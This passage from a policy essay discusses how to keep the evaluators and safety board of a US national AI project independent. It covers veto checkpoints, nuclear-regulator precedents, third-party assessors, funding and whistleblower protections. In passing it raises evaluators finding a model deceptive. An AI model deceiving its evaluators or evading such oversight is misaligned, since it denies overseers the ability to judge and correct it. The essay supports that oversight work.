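These estimates would be rough. Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, as she acknowledges, and the monitoring team would have no past cases to calibrate against. The estimates would be most useful for comparing one checkpoint with the next.

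### Where the members would come from

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing board members from CAISI, METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and staff for the special inspector general's office from much the same pool. She would also consider people who test weapons and other defence technology, and auditors and risk managers from other dangerous industries. She warns against choosing members for their record in machine learning generally. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

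The same survey found that people who knew these ideas tended to rate the risk higher. A board chosen for its knowledge of catastrophic risk would therefore probably be more worried than the average AI researcher, and opponents would accuse Congress of packing it. People in the White House and the AI companies already make this complaint about METR. Appointing a few members with experience in nuclear or aviation safety would help answer the accusation against the board.

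A small field also creates conflicts of interest. If METR tested the model while two former METR researchers sat on the board, those two would partly be judging their old colleagues. Each expert who joined the board or the inspector general's office would also leave one fewer to run tests, and the project would need about 31 evaluators for a full schedule of tests on three models a year. One or two board members from the specialist groups might be enough, provided they stood aside when their former employer's work was in dispute.

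Under this plan, the outside groups would have no vote. METR could test a model, conclude that it was deceptive and explain why to the board, but only the board could refuse permission. Hastings-Woodhouse would, however, let any member of a technical team halt a training run immediately if they feared an extreme and imminent danger. They would have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it in place. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests as an alternative that staff could only request a pause.

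The project could extend the same right to a standing team of outside evaluators. A training run would then be the only thing in the plan that outsiders could stop on their own authority. If a run cost $1 billion and lasted 100 days, halting it for an hour would waste about $400,000 of computing, which seems a reasonable price for an occasional false alarm.

### Advice or a veto: two nuclear regulators

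The United States has both weak and strong forms of nuclear oversight. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The department has to give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, also has five members, and it has nearly 3,000 staff. It makes binding rules, and a company can't run a reactor without its licence.

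Hastings-Woodhouse would model appointments on both bodies and powers on the commission. But the weaker body oversees the government's own secret work, which is much closer to a national AI project, and Congress let it only advise on weapons production. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the federal government owns, is a partial counterexample because its reactors need the commission's licences like anyone else's. However, its work is not secret, and it is not racing a competitor.

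Advice can have considerable force if the public hears it. The safety board normally publishes its recommendations, and the department's replies are public too, so a secretary who rejects a warning has to do so publicly. Secrecy would remove most of that pressure from a classified AI project. The scientists of the Manhattan Project had even less influence. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists who opposed the bomb's use against Japan wrote a report and a petition, without success.

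Purely advisory posts are also easy to abolish. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reports that the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of outside experts who advised the government on research.

A recent Supreme Court ruling has weakened the stronger version. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes this as the end of a ninety-year arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote her plan nine months before the ruling. If Congress created her board now, it could give members fixed terms, but a president who disliked how they voted could probably dismiss them. This is a realistic concern, since President Trump had already removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June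 2025.

A legal power to refuse would still be worth having. A president could get around it only by dismissing several people and persuading the Senate to confirm replacements, or by ignoring the law. Either would take time and attract attention, whereas a president can ignore advice without anyone outside the project knowing.

### Who checks the standard-setter?

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a more modest change to the current scheme for companies' models in October 2026. The NSA's director both helps set the classified standard and applies it, so nobody else with the right expertise is in a position to notice if the standard is wrong.

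Under the proposal, the Department of War would designate FFRDCs as third-party assessors. An assessor would examine the evaluation and report to the agencies, which would still make the final decision. This copies FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for who can be a trusted partner. The Federation accepts that another step would take time and money, but thinks the FFRDCs' existing contracts and facilities would keep both manageable.

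The proposal would add the second check that the secret benchmark now lacks. It also improves on FedRAMP in one respect, because FFRDCs would take no money from the developers they assess, whereas cloud companies usually pay their own assessors.

That advantage would disappear if the Department of War, which sponsors the four centres that the Federation names, also ran or funded the project. Under federal procurement rules, a sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years before the sponsor reviews it. A laboratory director whose agreement was soon due for review could feel pressure to soften an unfavourable assessment of the project, even if nobody at the department made a threat.

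A laboratory with a different sponsor would be more independent, unless that sponsor was also a partner in the project. Congress could provide a stronger remedy by paying for the work through a separate appropriation and requiring the assessor to send its report to Congress and the agencies at the same time. The sponsor could then no longer suppress the report, though it could still punish the laboratory later.

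A bill from Senator Mark Warner would make NSA review of frontier models compulsory and penalize companies that refuse, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This would give the government better information about companies. It would do little for a national project, because the government would already have access to the models and the NSA might be one of the project's main users.

The table compares the powers of these bodies. The last column reflects the law after *Slaughter*, which courts may still qualify for particular agencies.

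| Body | What it can see | Could it stop a model? | Who could remove its leaders or end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | What developers agree to show | No | The administration |
| FFRDC assessor | What its contract covers | No; agencies decide | The sponsoring department |
| Special inspector general | Any relevant records, by subpoena if necessary | No | The president, who must notify Congress |
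| A board like the one for nuclear weapons sites | Sites and records, by law | No; the project must answer its advice | Probably the president |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | The same as contractors on site | Yes, at four checkpoints | Probably the president |

### What could protect independence

Guaranteed funding is the simplest protection to arrange. If Congress set aside several years of money for evaluation, the project's leaders could not cut it after a bad report. Thirty-one evaluators at METR's highest advertised salary would cost about $15.6 million a year, which is more than CAISSI's whole budget but very small compared with a national project's. Congress should also make sure that each evaluating organisation keeps other sources of income, because one that depends on a single contract will worry about losing it, whoever funds it.

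Fixed terms now protect officials much less than they did. Even the rule that a president must notify Congress before dismissing an inspector general has proved weak. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required notice, and a federal judge found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. Private outsiders have an advantage over official ones because a president can't replace the director of a private group like METR with someone more agreeable, though he can cancel its contract and revoke its staff's clearances.

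GAO, the auditing office, would be safer still, because it answers to Congress and its head serves a 15-year term that a president cannot cut short alone. It has little expertise in frontier AI, but it could hire evaluators or borrow them from METR, Redwood and the universities. GAO could inspect the project and report on it but could not have a veto, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO's audits, so Congress would need to write GAO's right of access into the law that funded the project.

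The best arrangement seems to be for the outsiders to take daily instructions from whoever runs the secured room, while their contract, pay and final report go through an office that the president does not control. The relevant committees would receive the full classified report on the same day as the project's leaders. Committee members could say little about it in public, and few have staff who could judge a dispute about deception in language models. But they control the project's budget, and officials would at least know that someone else had read the warning.

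Individuals also need a safe way to report concerns, because an organisation may be too cautious to complain. US law protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

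She also recommends a formal process for settling technical disagreements, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case, and the complainant can appeal. In the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the complainant anonymous. It is unclear whether existing law protects people who use such a channel, so Congress would have to settle that. It should also name outside evaluators explicitly, since someone working under an unpaid research agreement might not count as a contractor.

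A legal duty to publish on fixed dates would be much safer for the public than a custom of publishing. CAISI stopped publishing reports because officials told it to. By contrast, the law requires the Pentagon's inspector general to report to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish each report within 60 days, leaving out anything that would harm national security. A similar law could require the project to publish how many models it had tested, which kinds of test it had run, and whether it had ever gone ahead against the evaluators' advice, none of which would help anyone build a model.

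A ban on evaluators moving straight into the project's staff would help keep them independent. An evaluator who hopes for a job with the training team has a reason to be agreeable, and the project would be the most exciting employer in the field and possibly the only one. But so few people have the necessary skills that a long ban might discourage some from becoming evaluators at all, and it could deprive the project of people it needed for its own safety work. A one-year wait, with pay, might be a fair compromise. Former project engineers could become evaluators sooner, since they would know where to look for problems, as long as they didn't assess their own work.

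### The case against a binding veto

Many officials would say that a race with China leaves no time for this kind of oversight. Cairncross has warned against regulating AI too heavily and wants closer cooperation with industry to counter China (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). A board that met four times for every model could slow the project enough to lose its lead, because the country's rivals would not have the same delays.

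If each of the four decisions held up work for two weeks, the board would add about eight weeks to each model. At the rate of algorithmic progress that RAND's researchers reported, a project that lost eight weeks of progress would need about 17 percent more computing to get the same result. A project with plenty of chips could make up for that. The loss might be smaller, because other research would continue while the board deliberated, and the evaluators could do much of their testing before the vote. It could also be far larger once AI systems do most of the research and make what used to be a year's progress in eight weeks. A two-week deadline for each decision would limit the delay, although the board should be able to refuse if the evidence was incomplete at the deadline.

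Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the United States to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, but she doubts that a country benefits from being first to build a system it cannot control. She adds that a single project could be stricter than competing companies. Anthropic's safety policy, as she described it in 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A national project would have no domestic rivals but would still have foreign ones, so this second argument is only partly convincing.

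The other complaint is that a board blurs responsibility. If it approves a model and disaster follows, the president can blame the board. If it refuses and China pulls ahead, voters cannot remove its members. Caputo sees a similar concern behind *Slaughter*, which gives the president more control and so makes it clearer whom the public should hold responsible. He agrees with the Court that accountability is lacking, but thinks its remedy weakens expert government just as advanced AI makes it more necessary.

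Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limiting the board to judging whether a model is technically safe to train or use. The president and the diplomats would decide everything else, including what to do about a rival during a pause. She admits that the boundary is blurred, since fear of a rival may affect how much risk a board member thinks acceptable.

Congress could go further and let the president overrule the board, but only with a signed statement of reasons that reached the relevant committees, along with the evaluators' report, within a day or two. That would make it clear that the president was responsible. It would weaken the board less than it might seem, because a president can probably dismiss the members anyway, and an open override would leave the board in place for the next decision.

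A president would probably need that power fairly soon. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project following her rules would have to pause. A board that applied its standard honestly might therefore refuse the first such model, just when the government was most afraid of falling behind.
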